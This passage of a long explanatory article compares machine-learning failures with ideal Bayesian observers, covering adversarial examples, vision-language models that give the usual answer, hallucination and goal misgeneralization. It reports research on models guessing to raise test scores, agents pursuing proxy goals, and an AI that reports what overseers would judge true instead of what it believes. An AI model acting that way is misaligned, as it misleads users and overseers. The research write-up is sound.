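| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

Making the networks wider or deeper did not help, and neither did increasing the number of training pictures to a million. Adversarial training did produce a robust network in one of the settings tried, but it was much less accurate than the optimal classifier.

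For the digits, these results rule out three of the four explanations that Bubeck and colleagues listed, leaving only the training method. A robust classifier exists, and the kernel machine came close to it with the same training data and a practical amount of computation, while classifying every test digit correctly. The argument is slightly weaker for faces, where the kernel machines averaged 95% accuracy and the networks 99.7%. The networks were also much closer to optimal robustness on digits than on faces. Fooling the network that told 4 from 5 took 70% of the change needed to fool the optimal classifier, compared with 27% for smiling.

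The networks made almost no errors on new pictures from their training distribution, so by the usual measure they were close to optimal. They differed from the optimal classifier on pictures that this distribution almost never produces. The original label of such a picture still has the highest posterior probability under the true distribution, so the network's answer is wrong, but training barely penalizes the mistake. A boundary close to the examples and one midway between the classes both fit the training data, so the learner's inductive bias determines which it learns. A support vector machine has a built-in bias toward the midway boundary, while ordinary network training evidently lacked a strong enough one.

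### From synthetic faces to real photographs

The synthetic pictures are somewhat blurred, which matters because much of the argument about adversarial examples concerns fine detail. Zhang and colleagues found that many of an ordinary network's correct but fragile classifications depend on such detail. When they filtered most of it out of the photographs that only the ordinary network had classified correctly, the network's accuracy on them fell from 100% to 23.7%. A model that produces blurred faces may therefore have removed the kind of predictive but fragile feature that Ilyas and colleagues described.

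The synthetic pictures resemble the originals in other ways. Networks trained on them were on average only five percentage points less accurate on real faces than networks trained on real faces. Richardson and Weiss also repeated the comparison with real photographs, using five of the face tasks and ten pairs of categories from CIFAR-10. The kernel machines were again the hardest to fool, but without a known optimum, we cannot tell from these results whether the networks' fragility was avoidable. On CIFAR-10, the kernel machines were also about 7% less accurate than the networks. They may have been robust partly because they missed fragile features that improve accuracy, as Ilyas and colleagues would predict.

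The relabelling experiments show that real datasets contain fragile features that predict the category, and the synthetic faces show that networks can be fragile even where robust classification doesn't reduce accuracy. Both can happen in the same network, so the two papers don't conflict. The synthetic faces also give a reason for caution about the medical results of Mouton and colleagues, whose robust networks were less accurate on ordinary images. Both studies used the same adversarial training method, TRADES, and it also lowered accuracy on the synthetic faces, where the optimal classifier shows that robustness required no loss of accuracy. Some of the accuracy loss that seems to come from robustness may therefore come from the training method.

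The evidence suggests that some attacks on an ordinary photograph classifier exploit features that predict the class well on the training distribution, while others exploit mistakes in learning. Testing an attack on separately trained networks helps distinguish the two, but it isn't conclusive, because networks with the same inductive bias could all make the same mistake.

### When a changed answer is justified

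Researchers usually test robustness by requiring that no change up to a chosen size alters the answer. This requirement can be unreasonable. In the example with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, if changes of up to 0.5 must not alter the answer for typical members of the first class, the classifier has to answer "first class" for everything within about 0.53 of zero. That range includes 40% of the second class, so accuracy falls from 98.7% to about 80%.

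The *Bayes error*, the error rate of the Bayes-optimal classifier, limits robustness as well as accuracy. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) defines robustness at a point as classifying every example in its neighbourhood correctly, which no classifier can do where the classes overlap. Consistency alone is too weak a standard, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is consistent. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) notes that accuracy often falls greatly, by 35% in one cited case, when training guarantees that no allowed change to the input can alter the answer. It considers the weaker requirement that allowed changes should rarely alter the answer. This is often enough in practice, though it offers less protection from an attacker who searches for the rare exceptions.

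Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, propose judging a model's changes of answer against the optimal classifier. Around any input, the optimal classifier gives the same answer out to some distance. A model should keep its own answer the same at least that far, but beyond that distance a change may be justified. The optimal classifier always meets this standard, however sensitive it is.

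Chowdhury and Urner use four points on a plane to illustrate the problem with a fixed limit. Two points on the left belong to different classes and are only 0.2 apart, while two on the right, also from different classes, are 1.1 apart. The left-hand pair allows a limit of at most 0.1. But a boundary that meets this limit everywhere may pass as close as 0.1 to a point on the right, where it could stay 0.55 away from both points. They also prove that setting a fixed limit even slightly too high can make the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

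Since the optimal classifier is usually unknown, they suggest a substitute that needs only labelled examples. For each training example, they find the nearest example with a different label and require the model to keep its answer for changes up to half that distance. They prove that when the labels contain no randomness, a simple learner that copies the label of the nearest example still approaches perfect accuracy after training examples are added this way. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) has a similar goal, a classifier with optimal accuracy that no equally accurate classifier can beat for robustness everywhere.

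Adversarial examples often fall in regions where the training distribution has zero probability. The label a classifier gives there doesn't affect its accuracy, so an optimal classifier could give any label. Chowdhury and Urner assign such inputs the label of the nearest region that real data occupy. This rule is sensible for photographs, where people expect a slightly altered picture of a dog to still be labeled a dog, but it adds an assumption about what the classifier is for.

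### Bayesian networks and human observers

Learning by Bayes' rule is a possible remedy if ordinary training produces a fragile boundary. A *Bayesian neural network* averages the answers from many possible settings of its weights, giving more influence to settings with a higher posterior probability. Its uncertainty estimates might also reveal an attack.

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that simple attacks fool Bayesian neural networks too. This held for every network they tested, whether trained with approximate methods or with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. The networks' uncertainty did not reliably expose the attacks, and attackers could even make a network reject ordinary images as unfamiliar. Earlier papers had reported that Bayesian neural networks were naturally robust, but Feng and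 colleagues traced the results they re-examined to programming errors and could not reproduce them after fixing the errors.

This does not mean that the ideal observer for images is fragile. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior over its weights, which people usually choose for convenience, whereas the optimal classifiers for the synthetic faces used the true distribution of images.

Adversarial changes to images can also influence people. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues briefly showed people images altered to fool several networks at once, and the alterations made people more likely to choose the targeted category. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues found a similar influence when people could look for as long as they liked. For example, when people were asked which of two altered versions of the same picture looked more like a cat, they chose the one altered towards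 "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

Attacks that work on several networks are more likely to exploit features of the data than flaws in one network, so these results fit the view that some of the changes contain real information about the category. They also mean that the phrase "features people do not use" is too strong, because people do not entirely ignore this information. But the changes only slightly shift people's answers in difficult choices, whereas the same kind of change can make a network confidently classify a dog as an aeroplane.

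## Vision-language and language models that answer with what is usual

Vision-language models often keep their answer when the picture has plainly changed. Given a photograph of a dog with five legs, many of them answer that it has four. Adversarial attacks cause the opposite mistake, in which a network changes its answer although the picture looks the same to people.

### Counting legs, ears and stripes

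Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used image-editing software to add one leg to each of 91 familiar animals. They also changed a single element in logos, flags, chessboards and other well-known designs. The five models in their main test, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17% overall and 2% for animals, and about 76% of their answers gave the usual number.

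Vo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, to find out where the error arises. Its vision encoder converts a picture into a list of numbers, which a language model uses to produce an answer. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output could tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones 95% of the time, and one trained on the language model's last layer could do so 89% of the time. The full model was right only 50% of the time, because it answered "four" to nearly everything. Information about the extra leg was therefore still present in the last layer but did not affect the answer. However, the model was right only 66% of the time when telling four rectangles from five, so it also counts badly when there is no usual number to bias its answer.

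Models released in 2026 do better but still make this mistake often. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and a rabbit with four ears, and tested 16 models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The usual number made up 39.1% of all answers to altered pictures, and other wrong numbers made up 11.4%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%, while the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B did better on altered pictures, at 64.6%. When people saw each picture for a few seconds, their majority answer was right for 97.5% of the altered ones.

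Turning on reasoning in four of the open-weight models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 percentage points on average. Changing the subject's name in the question, for instance from "parrot" to "animal", made almost no difference. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted helped slightly, which suggests recognizing the animal in the picture triggers the usual answer.

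### When "four" would be the best answer

An ideal observer also strongly expects dogs to have four legs. Suppose one photographed dog in a million has five legs, and the observer sometimes mistakes four legs for five or five for four. The table gives the probability that a dog has five legs when the observer counts five. The last column is for an observer who knows that a quarter of the pictures have been altered to add a leg.

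| How often the observer misreads the legs | One dog in a million has five legs | One picture in four shows five legs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 20 | 0.002% | 86% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| 1 time in a billion | 99.9% | almost 100% |

When the picture is sharp and every leg is clearly visible, misreadings are so rare that the evidence outweighs even this prior. "Four" is the best answer only if the count is noisy, perhaps because the picture is small, the legs overlap or the encoder has lost detail.

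A reading that is right 95% of the time, like the simple classifier's, is far too weak to overcome a prior of one in a million. But this doesn't justify the model's answer. The classifier used a crude average of the encoder's output, so it probably missed some of the evidence, and the picture itself contains more. People count the legs almost perfectly after two seconds, and Moondream, a model with only 2 billion parameters that was trained to count, was right about 74% of the altered animals. The prior of one in a million is also too extreme, because someone who asks how many legs a dog has may well have noticed something odd.

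Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what was visible. Average accuracy rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. If a mistaken prior were the only problem, this warning should have helped much more. Either the warning did not change the models' priors much, or the models counted too poorly for the change to help.

A stronger hint distinguishes between these explanations for two of the models that Vo and colleagues tested. They showed each model a normal animal and one with an extra leg, both labelled as examples, then told it that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs.

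| Model | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with examples and hint | Usual answers without help | Usual answers with examples and hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5% | 60.8% | 79.7% | 30.4% |
| o4-mini | 0.2% | 8.3% | 97.3% | 13.0% |

GPT-4.1 often counted the legs correctly once it stopped defaulting to the usual number. o4-mini also mostly stopped giving the usual number, but gave other wrong numbers instead. Its perception of the legs was evidently poor, so relying on the usual number was more reasonable than its near-zero score suggests.

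Another way to test the explanation is to make the evidence clearer. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave models cropped or enlarged views of the altered part of the image. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did better with these views, but several open-weight models did about the same or worse. In the main experiments, the prompts included the usual fact before the question, so some errors may come from deferring to the user.

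Models are more likely to miss a removed part than an added one. In tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, the models gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with parts removed, compared with 22–36% of those with parts added. An ideal observer could show a milder version of this pattern, because an unseen leg may be hidden behind another, whereas a visible fifth leg can't be explained that way. But the researchers had checked that the altered parts were in full view, and people had little trouble with these pictures.

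The leading models of late 2026 also fall back on the usual answer when the evidence is unclear. 虎嗅网's *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes a contest in which models drew words and phrases as simple graphics and guessed what the others had drawn. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 finished almost level at the top. Scores on ordinary words ranged from 70 to 87, but no model scored above 34 on phrases that reverse what is usual, such as "a mouse chasing a cat", which most guesses got wrong. The contest cannot show whether the drawings or the guesses were at fault, and if a sketch of a cat and a mouse is ambiguous, it is sensible to guess that the cat is chasing the mouse.

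### Pictures that resemble illusions

Famous illusions create a strong expectation because books and websites nearly always print the answer beside the picture. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) drew a version in which one line really is much longer. He made similar counterparts for nine other illusions, including an ordinary duck to pair with the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit.

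The three leading models in the test, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, treated most of these pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began with the false phrase "In the following visual illusion". An observer who trusts the questioner should give that phrase some weight, but no reasonable amount of trust justifies judging two very different lines equal. The models also reported illusions in some of the plain figures Ullman included as controls. The study used only ten sets of pictures, so it shows that the error exists but gives little idea of how common it is.

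Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, measured this tendency on a larger scale. They altered 27 classic illusions by varying amounts to reverse the correct answer, and made matching pictures without the misleading elements. A model scored only if it answered both a question and its opposite correctly, such as "Are the two targets the same?" and "Are the two targets different?". GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones. On the pictures without the misleading elements, the same alterations lowered its score from 96.6% to 52.2%.

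The drop on the matching pictures means that GPT-5 had trouble detecting many of the alterations. Some reliance on expectation would therefore be reasonable, since almost every published Müller-Lyer figure has equal lines. But an ideal observer would rely on expectation less as the real difference grew. Claude Opus 4.1 behaved somewhat like this, since its accuracy depended on the size of the alteration, while GPT-5 gave the memorized answer almost regardless of the size. Several Qwen models did poorly even on the matching pictures, and the researchers attribute their errors more to weak vision than to memory.

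Newer models appeared to do better in a test from October 2026. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) made 300 new drawings based on 25 illusions and put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with and without reasoning. When asked which line was *actually* longer, or the equivalent, Haiku without reasoning gave the illusory answer 13% of the time, and the other versions gave it 3% of the time or less. But the lines in all the illusion drawings were equal, so a model that recognized the figure and recalled the published answer would also have been right. Only drawings without the misleading elements contained real differences, which were 10%. The models mostly detected those, but the test doesn't show whether they would notice a real difference inside a familiar illusion, the hardest case, which GPT-5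 usually missed.

When asked which line *looked* longer, the models again gave illusory answers, even after being told that the lines were equal. This may not be an error, because the line with outward-pointing fins does look longer to people, and the question can reasonably be read as one about human perception. When Sonnet with reasoning picked a side, it picked the one predicted by the illusion 85% of the time. A fixed preference for "top" or "left" would have given 50%, because Watanabe had reversed the misleading elements in some of the drawings.

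Other answers are wrong however the question is read. In the Kanizsa figure, three discs with missing wedges seem to mark the corners of a white triangle. When Watanabe turned the wedges outward, which should remove the illusion, the models still reported a triangle 90–100% of the time. They also reported movement in patterns redrawn so that people should see none. The study had no human participants, so what people would see in these drawings is an assumption based on earlier research.

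### Ciphers and probable sentences

Language models that take no images make the same kind of error. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that we should understand a language model by asking what problem it was trained to solve. For most of training, that problem is predicting the next word of internet text. They therefore expected models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer is probable text, even on deterministic tasks, where that probability should not matter.

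The rot-13 cipher replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet, so "goat" becomes "tbng". Every coded message has exactly one solution. Yet GPT-4 decoded messages correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

The prior makes no difference to an ideal observer here, because the likelihood of the coded message is 1 under the correct sentence and 0 under every other. Prior expectations help only if the decoding is unreliable. Suppose a coded sentence reads "The fisherman moored his goat", and "boat" is 1,000 times as probable as "goat" at that point. If the observer decodes each letter correctly 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other 25 letters, reading a "g" favours "goat" by 0.9 to 0.004, or 225 to 1. "Boat" is still the better answer, with a probability of 82%.

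GPT-4's errors could therefore be a sensible way of coping with its own poor decoding. The fault to repair would then be the decoding, which a program of a few lines can do perfectly. Training puts little pressure on a model to decode better, because coded messages are rare online and coded nonsense is rarer still. McCoy and colleagues do not dismiss the models over such errors, and they find it remarkable that a system trained to predict words can decode rot-13 at all.

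Later in 2024 they repeated the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason step by step before answering. It decoded about 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable ones, and used more reasoning on the improbable ones. Reasoning made the decoding much more reliable, as one would expect from working through a cipher letter by letter, but a sentence's probability still affected accuracy.

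### Networks small enough to check

Nobody can compute the best possible prediction for text from the internet, but researchers can for the artificial tasks they use to train small transformers. One such task is *in-context learning*, in which a model has to work out a rule from examples in its input without any change to its weights.

In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of points that followed a linear rule with added noise. They drew the rules from a fixed list and varied the list's length. They compared the transformers with two predictors. The first is the Bayesian predictor for the training distribution, which assumes that the current rule is on the list and averages the listed rules, weighted by how well they fit the examples. The second assumes that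 the rule was drawn from a bell curve, and is equivalent to ridge regression, a standard statistical method.

A case with one number per rule shows how differently they behave. Suppose the list contains only lines with slopes of −1 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new line has a slope of 0.4. The model sees four points at *x* = 1, with an average height of 0.4. The first predictor compares the two slopes it knows and finds that 1 fits better, by odds of

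exp(2 × 4 × 0.4 / 0.25) = exp(12.8), or about 360,000 to 1.

It therefore predicts as if the slope were 1, and more points from the same line would make it still more certain. The second predictor, with a bell curve of standard deviation 1 for the slope, estimates

(4 × 0.4) / (4 + 0.25) ≈ 0.38.

The first predictor is optimal on the training distribution because no line there has a slope of 0.4. On new lines, it gives the usual answer with great confidence, much as the models did with five-legged dogs.

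When the list was short, the transformers behaved like the first predictor. Once it was long enough, they behaved like the second and could handle rules that had never been on the list. The list was still finite, so the first predictor was still optimal for the training data. Departing from it made the transformers slightly worse than optimal in training but better at generalizing, which is what the designers would have wanted.

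In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain the switch as Bayesian inference at a higher level. They model a transformer as weighting the two predictors by how well each fits the training data and how complex it is. Memorizing a longer list is more complex and gives a smaller advantage in accuracy, so longer lists favour the general rule. More training favours memorization, because a small advantage in accuracy adds up over many examples. Bayesian learners in general face the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

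Their account closely predicted transformers' outputs on three kinds of task, including how behaviour changed during training. It used a few parameters, fitted to the networks' behaviour, to set how strongly a network prefers simplicity. The close fit is good evidence that the networks follow this trade-off, but weaker evidence that their preference for simplicity has the right strength.

These results may explain why vision-language models count some things and recall others. The number of apples varies from picture to picture, so a model benefits from counting them. Dogs in pictures nearly always have four legs, so memorizing "four" is both simple and accurate. Nobody has tested this explanation by training a large model on animals with varied numbers of legs, although Moondream's training in counting offers some support for it.

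### Guessing when wrong answers cost nothing

Language models also make false statements that no expectation about the world supports, such as inventing a birthday for a little-known person. Researchers call this *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace it partly to the loss function. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so to maximize its score the model should guess even when *p* is 1%.

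A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, the expected score of a guess is

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The table gives the expected score of guessing, compared with zero for abstaining.

| Probability that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 point | Penalty of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
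| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3 points, when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in a test's instructions so that a model can decide when to abstain. They also prove that without a penalty, guessing scores better on average than abstaining, even if the model does not know which answers the grader will accept, because at least one answer has some chance of earning the point.

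*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists many of the most cited tests as graded in this way, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (programming problems). Developers choose between models partly by their test scores, although these scores are not a training objective. Some developers also train directly on rewards of the same form.

If the loss function causes the guessing, changing it should change the behaviour. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes such an experiment on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that rarely abstained. During further training, the model earned a point for either answering correctly or saying it was uncertain. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

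Retraining reduced correct answers from about 22% to 18% of all questions, and wrong answers from about 78% to 27%. The original model scores higher without a penalty (0.22 against 0.18), but the retrained model scores much higher when each wrong answer loses one point (−0.09 against −0.55). A company that looked only at the usual score, which has no penalty, would keep the original model even though it makes nearly three times as many errors.

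The retrained model was still not optimal for its new reward. It would have earned the full point on every question by saying "I don't know", yet it kept answering questions and got most of them wrong. A smaller reward for abstaining keeps constant abstention from being the best policy. If abstaining earns 0.3 points and wrong answers earn nothing, a model should answer whenever it is more than 30% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models.

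The loss function explains why a model guesses, but not why it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they argue, a model trained to match that text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. In these cases the evidence is poor, and guessing can be optimal for the trained objective even though the developers wanted the model to admit that it did not know. This does not justify the wrong answer about the five-legged dog, because "five" would have been scored as correct.

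## Goals that training does not tell apart

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues used the game to train an *agent*, a program that chooses actions and learns from the rewards they bring. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the monsters but usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

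The intended goal was to reach the coin. Going right was a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that earns about as much reward in training as the intended one. A level with the coin halfway along is a *distinguishing situation*, in which the intended goal and a proxy goal require different actions. The agent encountered no distinguishing situations in training, so its rewards gave no evidence about which goal the designers meant.

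### Lost skill, wrong reward or wrong goal

Agents can also fail by losing their skill. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, the agent lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the new partner and kept receiving penalties. The agent's input included these penalties, so it could have detected the problem, but following the partner had never been a mistake in training.

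In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, and the agent scores badly by it in the new setting. A wrongly specified reward is a different problem. If CoinRun's designers had accidentally rewarded reaching the right-hand end, an agent that ran past the coin would score well, and the fault would lie in the reward.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way that excludes both of these other failures. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if its developers could quickly tune it to do the task well there. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model trained with correct feedback is capable of the intended task in a new setting but performs some other task there instead. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

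Langosco and colleagues use a statistical test for goal misgeneralization. They calculate how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing one of a range of goals, and how probable it would be under a range of fixed movement rules with no goal. If the path is more probable under the goals and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and a 7% probability for one that got stuck after its starting point moved. The test needs a prior over goals, which is hard to choose, and the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds.

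### Moving the coin in a few levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin, and doing it in more levels helped further. Even agents trained without any such levels collected the coin more often than the researchers estimated they would touch an invisible one by accident, so they had not ignored it completely.

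"Going right" is a guess about what the agent had learned, since it might have been heading for the wall at the end. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies, one guiding the agent's movements and the other its estimates of reward.

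### What an ideal learner could conclude

An ideal learner would update the odds between the goals by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, as in the wolf and dog example. When the coin is always at the right-hand end, the reward in every level is equally likely under both goals, so this ratio is 1. A learner that starts out thinking "go right" is four times as probable as "reach the coin" will still think so after a hundred thousand levels. No learner could tell the goals apart from these rewards, so any preference between them has to come from its prior. The agent's choice in the moved-coin levels was wrong by its designers' standard, but it had not misused its evidence.

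One level that distinguishes the two goals changes this. Suppose the agent touches a coin halfway along and receives 10 points. If rewards are free of noise, this result is certain under "reach the coin" and impossible under "go right", so the posterior for "reach the coin" becomes 100%. With noise, the posterior rises more slowly. If the reward signal is wrong one time in ten, each distinguishing level multiplies the odds by 9, and the probability of "reach the coin" rises from 20% to 69% after one level and 95% after two.

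By this standard, an agent that still heads right after training on many levels that distinguish the goals is learning worse than it could. Langosco and colleagues found a case of this in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. They placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, so in many levels it was not in the corner itself. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

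The standard assumes a learner that considers goals directly, whereas training adjusts a network's weights. In the earlier example using the formula from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, a simpler solution with an average loss 0.01 higher was preferred until there were about 4,200 examples. If going right adds one unit of loss in each distinguishing level, and 1% of levels are distinguishing, the average difference is also 0.01. The learner would then need about 42 distinguishing levels, instead of one or two, before it favoured the coin.

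Training can also contain evidence that distinguishes two goals but give the agent little reason to use it. In Monster Gridworld, another environment from Shah and colleagues, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields destroy monsters but earn nothing. The researchers trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. In episodes of 200 steps, it went on collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes.

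An ideal learner would have known not to collect too many shields, because apples had earned points in training and shields had not. But reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scores well, and collecting too many shields barely lowered the score in short episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

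### Expected reward and worst-case regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse how much an agent loses in training by pursuing a proxy goal. Standard training maximizes expected reward, the average over the training levels. Their alternative minimizes the agent's *regret* on whichever mixture of levels makes it largest. Regret is the difference between the best reward possible in a level and the reward the agent gets.

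Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes and elsewhere in the rest, and an agent gets 1 point for finding it. The table compares three agents.

| Agent | Average reward in training | Largest regret in any maze | Average reward if the cheese is never in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Looks for the cheese, finds it 98% of the time in every maze | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
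| Always finds the cheese | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both standards rank the perfect agent first, but they disagree about the other two. By expected reward, the agent that ignores the cheese is better than the slightly clumsy one that looks for it. By worst-case regret, the agent that ignores the cheese is as bad as an agent can be. The same agent, with the same training evidence, therefore counts as nearly optimal or as a serious failure depending on the loss function.

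This matters because real training never reaches the exact optimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suppose that it stops at some agent whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, with rewards running from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. An agent that perfectly pursues the proxy goal loses at most 1 point in each of these levels and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training could stop at this agent. In deployment, it would lose more than β × *C* on average, where β is the share of distinguishing levels there and *C* is an amount of reward that it loses in each. The theorem proves only that training could produce such an agent, and whether it does depends on the learner's inductive bias.

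Minimizing worst-case regret rules out the agent that ignores the cheese, because an adversary who sees how the agent behaves can pick only mazes with the cheese away from the corner, where the agent's regret is large. Since some agent could act optimally in every level, the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that an agent within ε of the best on every possible mixture must be within ε of the minimum worst-case regret.

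Maximizing the worst-case reward would not work as well. If walls completely enclose the cheese in some mazes, an adversary that minimizes reward will choose those mazes, where every agent scores zero and has nothing to learn. Regret in those mazes is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose them.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, so designers must be able to create or simulate every kind of level that might occur in deployment. The reward must also be correct in the levels that distinguish between goals, which are often the unusual cases that designers thought about least.

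The agent must also be able to see everything relevant about the level. Suppose two levels look identical, but one requires going left and the other right. An agent can only guess, with a regret of 0.5. It could then pursue the wrong goal half the time in other levels without increasing its worst-case regret. Without full visibility, the theorem still holds in a weaker form, with an extra term for regret that no agent could avoid.

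Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an AI system that answers questions about things its developers cannot observe. If the developers judge every answer correctly in training, the goals "report what you believe" and "give the answer the developers would judge true" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different answers only when the developers would judge wrongly, and in those cases they cannot provide the correct reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

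### How many distinguishing levels agents need

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid. In the first, the proxy goal was to go to the corner where the cheese usually was, and in the second, to go to a dish that usually had the cheese on it. In the third, the mouse earned points by opening chests with keys, and the proxy goal was to collect keys for their own sake. Most training levels of this maze had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

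The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Standard training, which drew levels at random from the mixture, produced agents that pursued the proxy goal in the corner and key mazes until the share was about 10%. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this, even though the researchers had made the dish easier to use by encoding it six times in the agent's input. The agents that pursued the proxy goal were still skilled, as they did well in ordinary levels and reached the proxy goal in distinguishing ones.

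The training settings imply that each agent in the corner maze saw about 1.5 million levels. When 1% of levels were distinguishing, each agent saw about 15,000 of them, and standard training still produced the wrong goal. In the formula above, a preference for simplicity could explain this only if the complexity gap were about 1,100 instead of 5. These agents scored below the optimum even on their training distribution, but by at most 0.01 points per level, because distinguishing levels were so rare.

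In the regret-based methods, the adversary was a program that stored levels where the agent's estimated regret was high and repeatedly trained the agent on them. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also made altered copies of those levels. Every regret-based method worked in the corner maze at a share of 1%, and some worked at lower shares. When ACCEL was given the best possible score in each level, it worked in all three mazes at every share above zero, including 0.001%. Some of the regret-trained agents still missed the cheese in particular positions, and training took nearly twice as long.

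These methods succeed by collecting more of the levels that distinguish the goals, rather than drawing better conclusions from the same levels. When there were no such levels, they failed too, unless the researchers let ACCEL create some by moving the cheese.

In practice, nobody knows the best possible score in each level, so the researchers used the highest score the agent had achieved there as an estimate. In key mazes with few chests, agents rarely achieved a high score by luck, so the estimate was too low and the adversary missed the levels that mattered. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

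### What agents prefer when the goal is open

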